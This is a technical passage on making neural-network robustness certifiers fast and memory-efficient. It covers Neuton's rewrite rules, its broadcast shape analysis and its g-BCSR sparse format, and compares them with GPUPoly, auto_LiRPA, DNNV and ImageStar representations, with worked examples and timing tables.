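The ratio is much worse on real layers. With m = n = 500, the tensor of products has 125 million entries and takes 500 MB at 32-bit precision, while the result takes 1 MB. A program that also writes out the two repeated tensors needs another 1,000 MB. A batch of 100 would need 50 GB for the products alone, about twice the memory of the GPU that most teams used in the 2026 competition.

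The formula for D is a matrix product, and every tensor library has a fast routine for that. Both versions perform 500³, or 125 million, multiplications, but the literal version is slower because it also writes 500 MB of products to memory and reads them back. On a GPU that moves a terabyte per second, this takes about a millisecond, while the multiplications take about 0.01 milliseconds at ten trillion per second. A matrix routine loads small blocks of both matrices into fast on-chip memory, uses each number many times, and keeps a running sum, so the individual products never reach main memory. Ideally it moves only the 3 MB that the two inputs and the result occupy.

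General tensor compilers such as XLA can sometimes merge a multiplication with the sum that follows it, which would also avoid creating the large tensor. The compiler determines whether the merged operation would run as fast as a dedicated matrix routine. Singh and colleagues leave combining Neuton with such compilers to future work.

The literal translation gives the same result as ConstraintFlow's `map` as long as the user's rule returns zero for a zero coefficient, as c · L does. `map` visits only the neurons that occur in an expression, while the tensor version visits every column of C, including those that hold a zero, so a rule such as c · L + 1 would wrongly add 1 for every absent neuron. Singh and colleagues therefore require rules of the form c · g(n), where the choice of g may depend on the sign of c. The DeepPoly rule has this form, and according to their paper, so does every other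 use of `map` in neural-network certification.

### Keeping repeated dimensions implicit

Steps 1 and 2 only make copies, which a program can often avoid. Neuton's shape analysis labels every tensor with two lists. The intrinsic shape gives the size of each dimension in memory, and the broadcast factor gives how many times each dimension would repeat. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the shape the tensor would have if the program wrote it out in full.

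| Tensor in the multiplication | Intrinsic shape | Broadcast factor | Entries in memory for m = n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients C, with a third dimension added | [m, n, 1] | [1, 1, n] | 250,000 |
| Lower bounds L | [1, n, n] | [m, 1, 1] | 250,000 |
| Product | [m, n, n] | [1, 1, 1] | 125 million |

To read an entry along an implicit dimension, the program divides the position by the broadcast factor and rounds down. With an intrinsic size of 1 and a factor of 500, positions 0 to 499 all map to the single stored entry.

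Before an operation such as addition, the compiler has to give both tensors the same intrinsic shape. Neuton expands a dimension only where their sizes differ, rather than writing both tensors out in full. If a dimension has size 1 in one tensor and size 500 in the other, Neuton repeats the first tensor along that dimension. Suppose a rule computes u − l for 500 neurons that occur in the expressions of 500 others. Both tensors have the intrinsic shape [1, 500] and the broadcast factor [500, 1], so the program performs 500 subtractions instead of 250,000.

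The compiler also uses the labels to determine which axis to sum over at the end of a `map`. The product has two axes of length n, and only the first, k, runs over the pairs that `map` visits. Summing over the other would run without an error, but for v it would give the coefficients (1, 0) instead of the correct (½, ½). Neuton avoids this by keeping a stack of labels. It adds a label for the new axis when it enters a `map`, then removes the label and sums over that axis when it leaves. This also works when one `map` contains another.

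The program must store the summed axis in full. If one entry stood for 500 equal ones, summing the stored entries would give a result 500 times too small. Singh and colleagues prove that their rules for combining labels never make the summed axis implicit.

Shape analysis cannot shrink the product, however, because its 125 million entries are generally all different. Avoiding that tensor takes a rewrite rule.

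### Rules R1 to R4

Singh and colleagues describe four rules and prove each of them correct in exact arithmetic.

| Rule | Pattern | Replacement | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Repeat A and B, multiply entry by entry, then sum | Matrix product A · B | A repeats along the last axis, B along the first, and the sum runs over the axis between them |
| R2 | b ? x : y | b · x + (1 − b) · y | b is 0 or 1 in every entry, and neither x nor y contains a division |
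| R3 | (x ≥ 0) · x | max(x, 0) | The comparison is with 0 and involves the same x as the multiplication |
| R4 | (x ≤ 0) · x | min(x, 0) | As for R3 |

R1 replaces the four steps of the literal translation with one operation. Following the indices proves that the result is the same. After the repetitions, the two tensors hold A[i, k] and B[k, j] at position (i, k, j). Multiplying them elementwise and summing over k gives Σₖ A[i, k] · B[k, j], which is the matrix product by definition. A batch adds one more index, which both sides leave unchanged. Elementwise multiplication is commutative, so the compiler also accepts the two factors in reverse order.

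The condition on the axes is necessary. If the sum ran over j, the result would be A[i, k] times the sum of row k of B, and replacing that with a matrix product would give wrong bounds.

R2 replaces a conditional with arithmetic. If b is 1, the replacement is 1 · x + 0 · y = x, and if b is 0, it is 0 · x + 1 · y = y. Neuton doesn't apply R2 to conditionals that contain a division, because the replacement evaluates both branches, whereas the conditional needs only the selected one. For example, the upper line of the ReLU relaxation has slope u/(u − l). A neuron with l = u = 3 is always positive, so the conditional selects the branch that leaves the input unchanged, which doesn't use the slope. After R2, the program would compute 3/0 and multiply it by 0. In floating-point arithmetic, 3/0 is infinity, and zero times infinity is "not a number", which spreads to everything computed from it. Infinite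 bounds can cause the same problem without division, as the section on soundness explains.

By itself, R2 makes the program slightly slower, because it adds two multiplications, a subtraction and an addition per entry. It is useful because the real DeepPoly rule contains a conditional. With the sign rule restored, a step towards a lower bound is

D[i, j] = Σₖ (C[i, k] ≥ 0 ? C[i, k] · L[k, j] : C[i, k] · U[k, j]),

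where U is the table of upper bounds. R1 doesn't match this expression, because the conditional stands between the sum and the multiplications. A compiler that had only R1 would still create a tensor of 125 million entries for each branch. Writing b[i, k] for the truth value of C[i, k] ≥ 0, R2 changes the expression to

D[i, j] = Σₖ (b[i, k] · C[i, k] · L[k, j] + (1 − b[i, k]) · C[i, k] · U[k, j]).

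The program can now multiply b and C first, since both have one entry for each i and k, and the result is an ordinary m × n matrix. The sum splits into two, one with L and one with U. Each has the pattern that R1 requires, so R2 has to come before R1.

This regrouping works because the test depends only on the coefficient. If the test also depended on j, its truth values would fill an m × n × n tensor, which R1 could not remove.

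R3 and R4 simplify the two matrices that go into the products. R3 replaces (x ≥ 0) · x with max(x, 0), since both equal x when x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The same argument holds for R4, with ≤ and min. The second branch of the original conditional covers c < 0 rather than c ≤ 0, but the result is the same because a zero coefficient contributes nothing. The comparison has to be with zero, because for x = ½, (x ≥ 1) · x is 0 while max(x, 1) is 1. Neuton's implementation also has a shortcut that rewrites the two-branch conditional directly as the form with max and min.

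Together, the rules turn the step into

D = max(C, 0) · L + min(C, 0) · U.

For an upper bound, L and U swap. The lower bound of v = r₁ − r₂ serves as a test. Its coefficients (1, −1) split into (1, 0) and (0, −1). The lower line of r₁ has slope 0, so the first part contributes nothing. The upper line of r₂ is ½z₂ + 1, so the second part contributes −½z₂ − 1. The result is v ≥ −½z₂ − 1, the same bound that the sign rule gives one neuron at a time.

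R3 and R4 save far less than R1. Each replaces three operations (a comparison, a conversion from truth values to numbers, and a multiplication) with one, but all of these operations act on matrices of only 1 MB.

Before Neuton, programmers derived the matrix form by hand. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, write the lower bound on the output of a network with K affine layers as

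W⁽ᴷ⁾ D⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾ x + b.

The W matrices hold the weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of one ReLU layer. The sign of each incoming coefficient determines whether the slope comes from the lower or the upper line. R1 to R4 automatically derive a similar form from a rule for a single neuron, but they leave in some work that this form avoids.

In an affine layer, the lower and upper bounds of a neuron are the same expression, so L and U both equal W. The rewritten step computes max(C, 0) · W + min(C, 0) · W, which takes two matrix products, although the sum equals C · W. None of the four rules makes this simplification. In a ReLU layer, L and U are diagonal, so the handwritten version only rescales the columns of C, which takes 250,000 multiplications for a 500 × 500 matrix. An ordinary matrix product takes 125 million, nearly all of them by zero. Neuton addresses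 this second problem through its storage format, which keeps a diagonal matrix as a single list of numbers.

### General-purpose compiler passes

Neuton also applies several optimisations that compilers for ordinary programs have used for decades. Singh and colleagues name four of them.

Common-subexpression elimination finds an expression that occurs more than once and computes it once. The upper line of the ReLU relaxation has the slope u/(u − l) and the constant −lu/(u − l), so the program can calculate u − l once and use it in both. This is correct as long as u and l do not change between the two uses.

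Loop-invariant code motion moves a calculation that gives the same result in every iteration out of the loop. Neuton compiles `traverse`, the backsubstitution construct, into a loop that usually goes back one layer per iteration. If a rule uses a quantity that depends only on the input region, the program can compute it before the loop starts. For a network with nine layers, this replaces up to nine identical calculations with one.

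After the rewrite rules run, dead-code elimination removes calculations whose results the program never uses, and copy propagation removes variables that merely duplicate others. For instance, once R1 has replaced the sum with a matrix product, the old repetitions and entry-by-entry multiplication may remain in the program, and dead-code elimination can delete them. If another calculation also used the tensor of products, the program would still have to create it, and R1 would save little memory.

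Singh and colleagues timed Neuton with the rewrite rules, the sparse format, or both switched off, but never without these general passes, so their timings do not show how much the passes contribute.

### Interval bounds from midpoints and radii

Other verification tools contain optimisations of the same kind, which their programmers worked out by hand. The best-known example for intervals comes from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a paper about training networks so that interval bounds can certify them.

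The interval rule for an affine layer has the same sign test as backsubstitution. Writing W⁺ for max(W, 0) and W⁻ for min(W, 0), the new limits are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

which takes four products of a matrix and a vector. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its midpoint μ = (u + l)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2 instead, and compute

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

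Adding and subtracting the original formulas shows that the result is the same. The sum l′ + u′ is (W⁺ + W⁻)(l + u) + 2b, and W⁺ + W⁻ is W. The difference u′ − l′ is (W⁺ − W⁻)(u − l), and W⁺ − W⁻ is |W|. Dividing both by two gives the formulas for μ′ and r′. For example, with weights (1, −1), zero bias, and inputs in [0, 2] and [1, 3], the midpoints are 1 and 2 and both radii are 1. The new midpoint is therefore −1 and the new radius is 2, which gives the interval [−3, 1]. The original formulas give the same limits, 0 − 3 = −3 and 2 − 1 = 1.

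This cuts the number of products from four to two, so six layers of 500 neurons take 3 million multiplications instead of 6 million. The multiplications that disappear all involve a zero, since every weight is zero in either W⁺ or W⁻. ReLU is simpler to apply to l and u, so the program has to convert from the midpoint form to these bounds and back at every activation layer, but that takes only a few operations per neuron. A compiler using only R1 to R4 would produce the version with four products, because none of these rules provides the further algebraic step needed to reach the midpoint form.

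### Simplifying the network first

Neuton's rules operate on the certifier. Another approach is to simplify the network before certification. *DNNV* (2021) describes a framework that converts networks and properties into forms that many verifiers accept, and that also rewrites the network's graph of operations.

Its main example is batch normalisation, an operation that rescales and shifts each channel of a layer to make training more stable. Once training is over, the mean μ and variance σ² that it uses are fixed numbers, and the operation turns z into s(z − μ) + β, with s = γ/√(σ² + ε). Here γ and β are learned parameters and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the preceding layer computes z = Wx + b, then the two together compute

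sWx + s(b − μ) + β,

which is again an affine map. DNNV therefore multiplies the weights by s, adjusts the bias and deletes the normalisation. The same method works for convolutions. The condition is that the mean and variance really are fixed. During training they depend on the other examples in the batch, and the operation is not affine.

The simplification saves little time in a tool that handles normalisation efficiently, because in backsubstitution the normalisation only rescales the coefficient matrix, as a ReLU step does. The main benefit is that more tools can analyse the network. The verifiers Neurify and Marabou do not explicitly support batch normalisation, but they can analyse such networks once they have been simplified. DNNV includes six other simplifications, which also remove unsupported structures or merge several operations into a more common one.

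A simplified network computes the same function as the original, but a certifier may not compute the same bounds for it. Folding in batch normalisation leaves interval bounds unchanged, because batch normalisation multiplies each neuron by a single number and the neuron's interval scales by that number whether or not the layers are merged. Merging two general affine layers, however, can make interval bounds tighter.

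Gowal and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They merge the subtraction of two class scores, which a robustness proof needs, into the last affine layer. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 4] and the two scores are h + 1 and h. Interval analysis of the scores gives [1, 5] and [0, 4], so the difference could apparently be as low as −3. After the merge, h cancels and the difference is exactly 1. The merge removes a layer from the analysis and lets an interval certifier prove a property it otherwise could not, so it changes that certifier's algorithm. It makes no difference for full backsubstitution, which already carries affine expressions through affine layers exactly.

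### Combining coefficients and losses in auto_LiRPA

The library auto_LiRPA extended backsubstitution to networks whose layers do not form a simple chain. In residual networks, for example, each block adds its input to its output, so a neuron can influence the output along several paths. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the library handles this. The algorithm counts the later operations that still have to send coefficients back to a given layer. When the count reaches zero, it adds the coefficients together and then substitutes that layer's bounds.

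Following each path separately would take much longer, because a chain of ten residual blocks has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. It would also give looser bounds. If a neuron r with bounds [0, 2] reaches the output with coefficient 1 along one path and −1 along another, the combined coefficient is 0 and r contributes nothing. Bounding the two paths separately gives lower bounds of 0 and −2, which sum to −2. A compiler must therefore not move the sign rule inside a sum of coefficients, even though ordinary multiplication distributes over sums.

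The same paper introduced loss fusion, which speeds up training for certified robustness. Such training needs an upper bound on the loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual method first bounds the difference between the correct class score and every other score, then computes the loss from these bounds. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this takes a coefficient matrix with 199 rows, one for each difference. Loss fusion treats the loss as the last operation of the network, so the matrix has only one row because the loss is a single number. Xu and colleagues report that training became about a hundred times as efficient, which allowed them to train with this kind of bound on Tiny ImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet for the first time.

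Loss fusion also tightens the bound on the loss. The older method assumes that every wrong class reaches its worst score on the same input, which may be impossible. Loss fusion is therefore another change of algorithm, and part of its benefit in training may come from the tighter bounds.

The time saved by loss fusion depends on how the certifier bounds the hidden neurons. If it uses interval bounds, as in CROWN-IBP, the output rows account for most of the multiplications, so reducing them from 199 to one saves a lot of time. With full backsubstitution, most of the computation is spent on bounding the hidden neurons, and loss fusion does not reduce that part.

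## Storing only the entries that matter

The rewrite rules stop a certifier from creating huge intermediate tensors, but most entries in the remaining matrices are zero. A program that leaves out the zeros saves memory, and one that also skips them when multiplying saves time. Researchers use the word sparsity for several situations in which this is possible:

- Most columns of a coefficient matrix are empty, because the expressions refer to neurons in only one or two layers.
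- The entries for one layer follow a regular pattern, such as a diagonal for a ReLU layer or a small shifted patch for a convolution.
- Some rows are unnecessary, because the certifier already knows whether the neuron's ReLU is on or off.
- The network has many zero weights, because someone pruned it.
- A semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that some verifiers solve, contains a large matrix constraint that splits into smaller ones.

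Neuton's storage format, g-BCSR, exploits the empty columns and the regular patterns.

### Columns for the whole network

An expression in ConstraintFlow can refer to any neuron, so a literal translation reserves a coefficient for every neuron in the network. The 500 × 500 matrices in the previous section had columns only for the layer in use.

A network with 500 inputs and six affine layers of 500 neurons, each followed by a ReLU layer, has 13 groups of 500 neurons, or 6,500 in all. The coefficient matrix for one layer has a row for each neuron in that layer and a column for each neuron in the network, which makes 500 × 6,500 = 3.25 million entries. During backsubstitution, the layer's expressions refer to only one group at a time, so at least 3 million of these entries are zero.

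The table of lower bounds has a row and a column for every neuron, which makes 42.25 million entries, or 169 MB at four bytes each. If the table is divided into 169 blocks of 500 × 500, only 12 have nonzero entries. Six hold the weights of the affine layers, and the other six belong to the ReLU layers and are diagonal, because each ReLU output depends on a single input. Storing only the weights and diagonals takes 1,503,000 numbers, or 6 MB.

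Networks with skip connections, such as residual networks, have slightly fuller matrices. An expression in these networks can refer to two layers at once, so a row can have two occupied blocks.

### A convolution as a matrix

Convolutions have far more zeros inside a block. Suppose a layer applies one 3 × 3 filter to a 28 × 28 image, without padding. The output has 26 × 26 neurons, and the one at position (i, j) is

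Σ w[a, b] · x[i + a, j + b], with a and b running from 0 to 2,

plus a bias. To write this as a matrix, number the pixels and the outputs row by row, starting from 0. The weight w[a, b] then appears in row 26i + j and column 28(i + a) + (j + b). The first row has its nine weights in columns 0, 1, 2, 28, 29, 30, 56, 57 and 58. The second row has the same nine weights one column further to the right.

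The matrix has 676 rows and 784 columns, or 529,984 entries. Only 676 × 9 = 6,084 of them can be non-zero, and these are copies of just nine weights. The amount of storage depends on how much of this pattern the format can express:

| Format | Numbers stored | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | 529,984 | Every entry |
| COO | 18,252 | A value, a row number and a column number for each non-zero entry |
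| CSR | 12,845 | A value and a column number for each non-zero entry, and 677 row offsets |
| One patch per row | 6,084 | Nine values for each output neuron |
| Filter only | 9 | The weights |

The last two formats also need a few numbers, such as the stride, that determine where each patch lies.

### Why the standard formats fit badly

COO (coordinate format) and CSR (compressed sparse row) allow non-zero entries anywhere in the matrix, so they have to record a position for each one. UXL Foundation's *Sparse storage formats* specifies CSR as an array of values, an array of their column numbers, and an array that marks where each row begins. For the convolution, CSR takes about a fortieth of the space of a dense matrix. For a fully connected block of 500 × 500, it takes about twice the space, storing 500,501 numbers instead of 250,000.

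The position numbers also slow the arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original DeepPoly program stored a position number, the neuron's index, with every coefficient. This format doesn't suit processors that apply one instruction to many neighbouring numbers at once.

BCSR (block compressed sparse row) records one position per block instead of one per entry, but all its blocks must be the same size, and network layers rarely are. An MNIST network may have layers of 784, 500 and 10 neurons. The largest common divisor of these sizes is 2, so blocks that line up with every layer boundary can be at most 2 × 2, and a 500 × 784 weight matrix would need 98,000 of them. Larger blocks would cross the boundaries and include unnecessary zeros. They also waste space on diagonals, since storing a diagonal of 500 numbers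 in 100 × 100 blocks takes 50,000 entries.

All three formats treat a missing entry as zero. That is correct for coefficients but wrong for numerical bounds, which a certifier initialises to −∞ and +∞. If the certifier has bounded 500 of 6,500 neurons, these formats must explicitly store the infinite bounds of the other 6,000. Leaving them out would be unsound, because the certifier would read each missing lower bound as 0.

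### The g-BCSR format

Singh and colleagues define a g-BCSR tensor as a tuple (d, S, B, Z):

- d is the background value, which can be any number or infinity
- B is a list of blocks that do not overlap
- S gives the position at which each block starts
- Z is the shape of the full tensor

Each block is a pair (b, Θ). The core b holds the stored numbers, and Θ holds the parameters that determine where they go. To read the entry at position i, the program looks for a block that has an entry there. If block k does, the value is

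b_k[π_k(i − s_k)],

where s_k is the block's starting position and π_k converts a position inside the block into a position in its core. If no block has an entry at i, the value is d.

For a diagonal block, π maps (j, j) to j, and the other positions have no entry. For the convolution above, π maps the position in row 26i + j and column 28(i + a) + (j + b) to the filter weight (a, b). Singh and colleagues define the map in the opposite direction, from the core to the block, and require that no two stored numbers share a position. That works for a diagonal block, but each filter weight appears at 676 positions, so only a map from positions to stored numbers covers all the block types.

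| Block type | Core | Parameters | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Every entry | None | Fully connected layers, and anything without a special pattern |
| Diagonal | The diagonal | Which two dimensions it runs along | ReLU layers |
| Stencil | One copy of the filter | Stride and padding | Convolutional layers |
| Window | A separate patch for each row | Stride and padding | Backsubstitution from a convolutional layer |
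| Broadcast | One copy of a repeated slice | The axis and the number of copies | Values that a whole batch shares |
| Uniform | One number | None | Regions where every entry is the same |

Broadcast blocks save memory when a certifier analyses many images together. In the network with 6,500 neurons, the lower-bound table for a batch of 100 images stores one copy of the 1.5 million weights and 3,000 slopes for each image, which takes about 7 MB. Separate dense tables for the 100 images would take 17 GB.

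### Adding and multiplying blocks

A sparse format is useful only if the program can calculate with it directly. To add two tensors, Neuton first adds their background values, which gives the background of the result. It then finds which blocks overlap. Overlaps can form chains, as when a block of the first tensor overlaps one of the second, which overlaps another of the first. Neuton puts all the blocks in a chain into one group.

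Neuton splits a group of blocks into smaller ones when the blocks differ along at most one dimension, and otherwise merges them into the smallest rectangle that contains them all. For example, suppose two blocks cover the same rows, one in columns 1 to 4 and the other in columns 3 to 6. Neuton splits them into columns 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and only columns 3–4 need any additions if the background is zero.

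Merging can lose much of the sparsity. For example, ten 100 × 100 blocks could lie along a diagonal, alternating between the two tensors, with each block sharing a 10 × 10 corner with the next. Together they cover 99,100 positions, but the rectangle around them has 910 × 910 = 828,100. Singh and colleagues call the best choice between merging and splitting an open problem, and report that their heuristic works well in practice.

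Where a block of one tensor meets only the background of the other, Neuton can often skip the arithmetic. Two properties of the operation make this possible:

- An identity leaves every number unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If the background is the identity, Neuton copies the block.
- An annihilator turns every number into itself, as 0 does in multiplication. If the background is the annihilator, Neuton drops the block.

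In all other cases, it combines the background value with the block's entries explicitly. Similar shortcuts apply to operations on two blocks. Multiplying a dense block entry by entry with a uniform block of ones returns the dense block. Doing the same with a diagonal block leaves only the diagonal, so it takes n multiplications instead of n².

Matrix multiplication uses a different test for which blocks interact. A block in columns 501–1,000 of the first matrix combines only with rows 501–1,000 of the second. Neuton therefore pairs blocks when the columns of the first overlap the rows of the second, multiplies each pair, and adds the products where they overlap in the result.

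In the network with 6,500 neurons, one backsubstitution step multiplies a 500 × 6,500 coefficient matrix by a 6,500 × 6,500 table. With dense matrices, this takes 21 billion multiplications. But only one block of the coefficient matrix is nonzero, and it has to be multiplied by only one block of the table. The step therefore takes 125 million multiplications if the table's block holds weights, or 250,000 if it is diagonal.

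This method requires a background of zero in both matrices. Suppose the program needs a lower bound for 2p + 3q. It has the bound p ≥ 1 but no lower bound for q yet, so q's bound is the background value −∞. The correct result is −∞, but multiplying only the blocks would skip q and return 2, which is unsound. The left matrix always holds coefficients, so its background is zero, and Neuton checks this. If the right matrix has a non-zero background, Neuton converts both matrices to dense form before multiplying them, which loses the saving for that operation.

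Keeping track of the blocks adds to the runtime. Their pattern depends on the certifier, the network and the current step of backsubstitution, so Neuton has to work out the overlaps while the certifier runs. Small networks gain less because their blocks contain little arithmetic to save. Even so, when Singh and colleagues switched off g-BCSR, runs became 11.1 times slower on average across all eight certifiers and 32 networks, counting only the runs that finished.

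### How backsubstitution fills the matrix

A coefficient matrix that starts with nine stored numbers can lose its pattern within a few steps. If we add a ReLU layer and a second 3 × 3 convolution to the earlier example, the final layer has 24 × 24 = 576 neurons. To bound them, the certifier starts with the second filter, a stencil block.

The step through the ReLU layer multiplies each column by a different neuron's slope. Every row still has nine non-zero entries, but their values now differ from row to row, so the stencil becomes a window block. The slopes also depend on the image, so each image in a batch now needs its own block.

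The step through the first convolution replaces each of a row's nine neurons with nine pixels. Many of these pixels are the same, so together they form a 5 × 5 patch.

| Coefficient matrix | Non-zero entries per row | Numbers stored for one image | Numbers stored for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 of 676 | 9 | 9 |
| After the ReLU layer | 9 of 676 | 5,184 | 518,400 |
| After the first convolution | 25 of 784 | 14,400 | 1,440,000 |

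The dense matrix after the last step would have 451,584 entries per image, so the window block is still about 31 times smaller. The saving in arithmetic is much larger. Multiplying each of the 5,184 coefficients by nine weights takes 46,656 multiplications, compared with 305 million for the dense product.

The patch grows with each layer. With 16-channel layers like the one in the section on costs, a row has up to 144 non-zero coefficients after one layer, 400 after two and 4,624 after eight. After sixteen layers the patch is 33 positions wide, so it covers the whole 32 × 32 grid for neurons near the centre.

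If backsubstitution starts from a fully connected layer, the sparsity pattern is lost at once, because every row involves every neuron in the layer before, and the matrix stays dense all the way to the input. Image classifiers usually end in fully connected layers, but these have few neurons, so most of the rows belong to the convolutional layers, where storing patches saves the most.

### GPUPoly's dependence sets

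GPUPoly, the verifier that Müller and colleagues built in 2021, runs DeepPoly on a GPU and stores one patch per row. The GPU implementations they compared it with used ordinary matrix products and ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

Its central idea is the dependence set. The first dependence set of a neuron x, written D¹(x), contains the neurons from which the network computes x directly. Further sets follow by repetition:

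Dᵐ(x) = D¹(Dᵐ⁻¹(x)).

After m steps of backsubstitution, the expression for x can refer only to neurons in Dᵐ(x). For convolutional layers, this set is a box that includes all channels. Its width W starts at 1, and each step back through a layer with filter width f and stride s changes it to

(W − 1) · s + f.

Two 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give widths of 3 and 5, as in the example above. With stride 2, the width grows much faster, from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. Without padding, the corner of the box is the neuron's position multiplied by all the strides so far. GPUPoly can therefore calculate where every coefficient belongs instead of storing its position.

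The coefficients for each neuron form a small dense array, which suits a GPU. In each step, GPUPoly multiplies every coefficient in the array by the filter weights and adds the products to a larger array. It does this for many rows and channels in parallel. In a residual network, it follows the two branches of a block separately and adds their coefficients where the branches meet. The two arrays can differ in size, so it has to align them before adding.

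GPUPoly also loses part of the saving because it stores each coefficient as an interval to account for rounding errors. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

### Dropping rows that are already decided

Once the certifier knows that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, tighter limits would not improve the relaxation, so GPUPoly leaves that neuron out of backsubstitution. Its procedure has four steps:

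1. Compute interval bounds for the whole network, which takes little time.
2. At each ReLU layer, copy the rows of the undecided neurons into a smaller matrix, along with a list of their original row numbers.
3. Backsubstitute the smaller matrix. Check the bounds regularly on the way, and remove any row whose neuron has become decided.
4. Use the list to assign the new bounds to the right neurons, then update the intervals of the later layers.

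A GPU assigns one thread to each row, and the threads must copy the rows they keep to different positions so that they don't overwrite each other. GPUPoly marks undecided rows with 1 and the others with 0, then uses a running total of the marks to determine where each kept row goes. If the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1, the kept rows go to positions 0, 1 and 2, and the list of original rows is 0, 2, 3. The same mechanism lets GPUPoly process a matrix in portions when it doesn't fit in memory.

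Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the original DeepPoly program on the first 500 test images for six networks. Both programs proved the same number of properties. DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor and GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 with 16 GB of memory.

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly, median | GPUPoly, median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,010 | Standard | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 900 |
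| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | Standard | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 3,010 | Standard | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The paper's text gives a speed-up of up to 250 times on the networks with standard training, which does not match these medians. The ratios also combine several causes. The 6×500 networks have no convolutions, so dependence sets cannot explain their gain. DeepPoly already skipped zeros in convolutional layers, so the other ratios do not measure the value of sparse storage.

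The much larger ratios in the lower half of the table come mostly from dropping rows. DiffAI trains a network to be easy to certify, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Müller and colleagues showed this more directly by testing the same residual architecture with different training. ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons, took a median of 397 seconds to verify after ordinary adversarial training (which uses attacks on the network as training examples) and 16.9 milliseconds after DiffAI training. The dependence sets were identical, and the DiffAI-trained network was checked against a perturbation about 16 times as large.

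On networks trained for certification, verification finishes almost immediately for most images, but a few images leave many ReLUs undecided and take orders of magnitude longer. The total time for a test set can therefore be much more than the median time multiplied by the number of images.

GPUPoly dropped rows without losing the precision that interval bounds lose. On the MNIST 6×500 network, it proved 7,291 of 9,844 images robust. CROWN-IBP took only 0.13 milliseconds per image but proved none. Newer tools still use the idea. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that starts with interval bounds and backsubstitutes from a hidden layer only if that layer has undecided ReLUs.

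### Patches in auto_LiRPA

Early GPU implementations had difficulty with backsubstitution through two successive convolutions. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, they either flattened at least one of the filters into a full matrix or used general sparse matrices for both. CROWN-IBP mostly avoids this difficulty because its only backward pass starts from the last layer, which is small and fully connected.

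The library auto_LiRPA solves the problem with a format called patches, which stores a small array of coefficients for each output neuron, with dimensions for channels, height and width. A single stride and padding for the whole layer determine where the arrays lie. For the 16-channel layer, this takes 16,384 × 144 = 2.4 million numbers, or 9 MB, while the full coefficient matrix takes more than 1 GB. A copy of the library's README at Ecosyste.ms lists a memory-efficient GPU implementation of backward bounds for convolutional layers under October 2020.

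This storage is nearly the same as GPUPoly's, but without the intervals for rounding errors. The library has to update the stride and padding at every convolution. It also has to convert the patches to an ordinary matrix when they grow larger than the layer they refer to, or when backsubstitution reaches a layer without a grid structure. If it bounds only the undecided neurons, it also stores their positions.

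Patches do not reduce the memory used by the adjustable ReLU slopes, which took up most of the memory in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's branch-and-bound experiments. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* includes a separate setting that makes all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes during optimisation. This saves memory on very large models but restricts the choice of slopes, which can loosen the bounds.

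### ImageStars and their sparse version

Verifiers that move forwards through the network face the same problem from the other side. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced the ImageStar in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) to represent a set of images. In the notation of Tumlin and colleagues, whose tool NNV3 still uses it, the set contains every image

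x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is an anchor image, the generators v₁ to vₘ are images that describe possible changes to it, and the inequality limits the values of the coefficients α. Because the generators keep the shape of an image, a verifier can apply a convolution to each one without turning the filter into a 676 × 784 matrix. The verifier must also store P and q, which grow as over-approximated ReLUs add constraints.

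The number of generators depends on the property. If an attacker can change five pixels, five generators are enough. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image can change independently, the set needs 784 generators with 784 entries each, or 614,656 numbers in total, although each generator has only one non-zero entry.

SparseImageStar, a later variant, avoids most of this by storing only the generators' non-zero entries and their positions. After the first 3 × 3 convolution, the generators have non-zero entries in the same 6,084 positions as the convolution matrix, because each generator corresponds to one column of that matrix. Storing each value with its row and column numbers, as in COO, takes 18,252 numbers instead of 529,984.

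COO stores three numbers for each non-zero entry, so it saves space only while less than a third of the generators' entries are non-zero. For the 28 × 28 image, the share exceeds a third after eight 3 × 3 convolutions, when each neuron depends on 17 × 17 = 289 of the 784 pixels. This count leaves out the generators that undecided ReLUs add, each of which starts with a single non-zero entry.

### Pruned weights

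Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller or faster, but the coefficient matrix does not stay sparse. Suppose two 500 × 500 weight matrices each have 10% of their weights left, in random positions. Each entry of their product is a sum of 500 terms, and each term has a 1% chance of being non-zero. The chance that all 500 terms are zero is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a single step fills more than 99% of the coefficient matrix.

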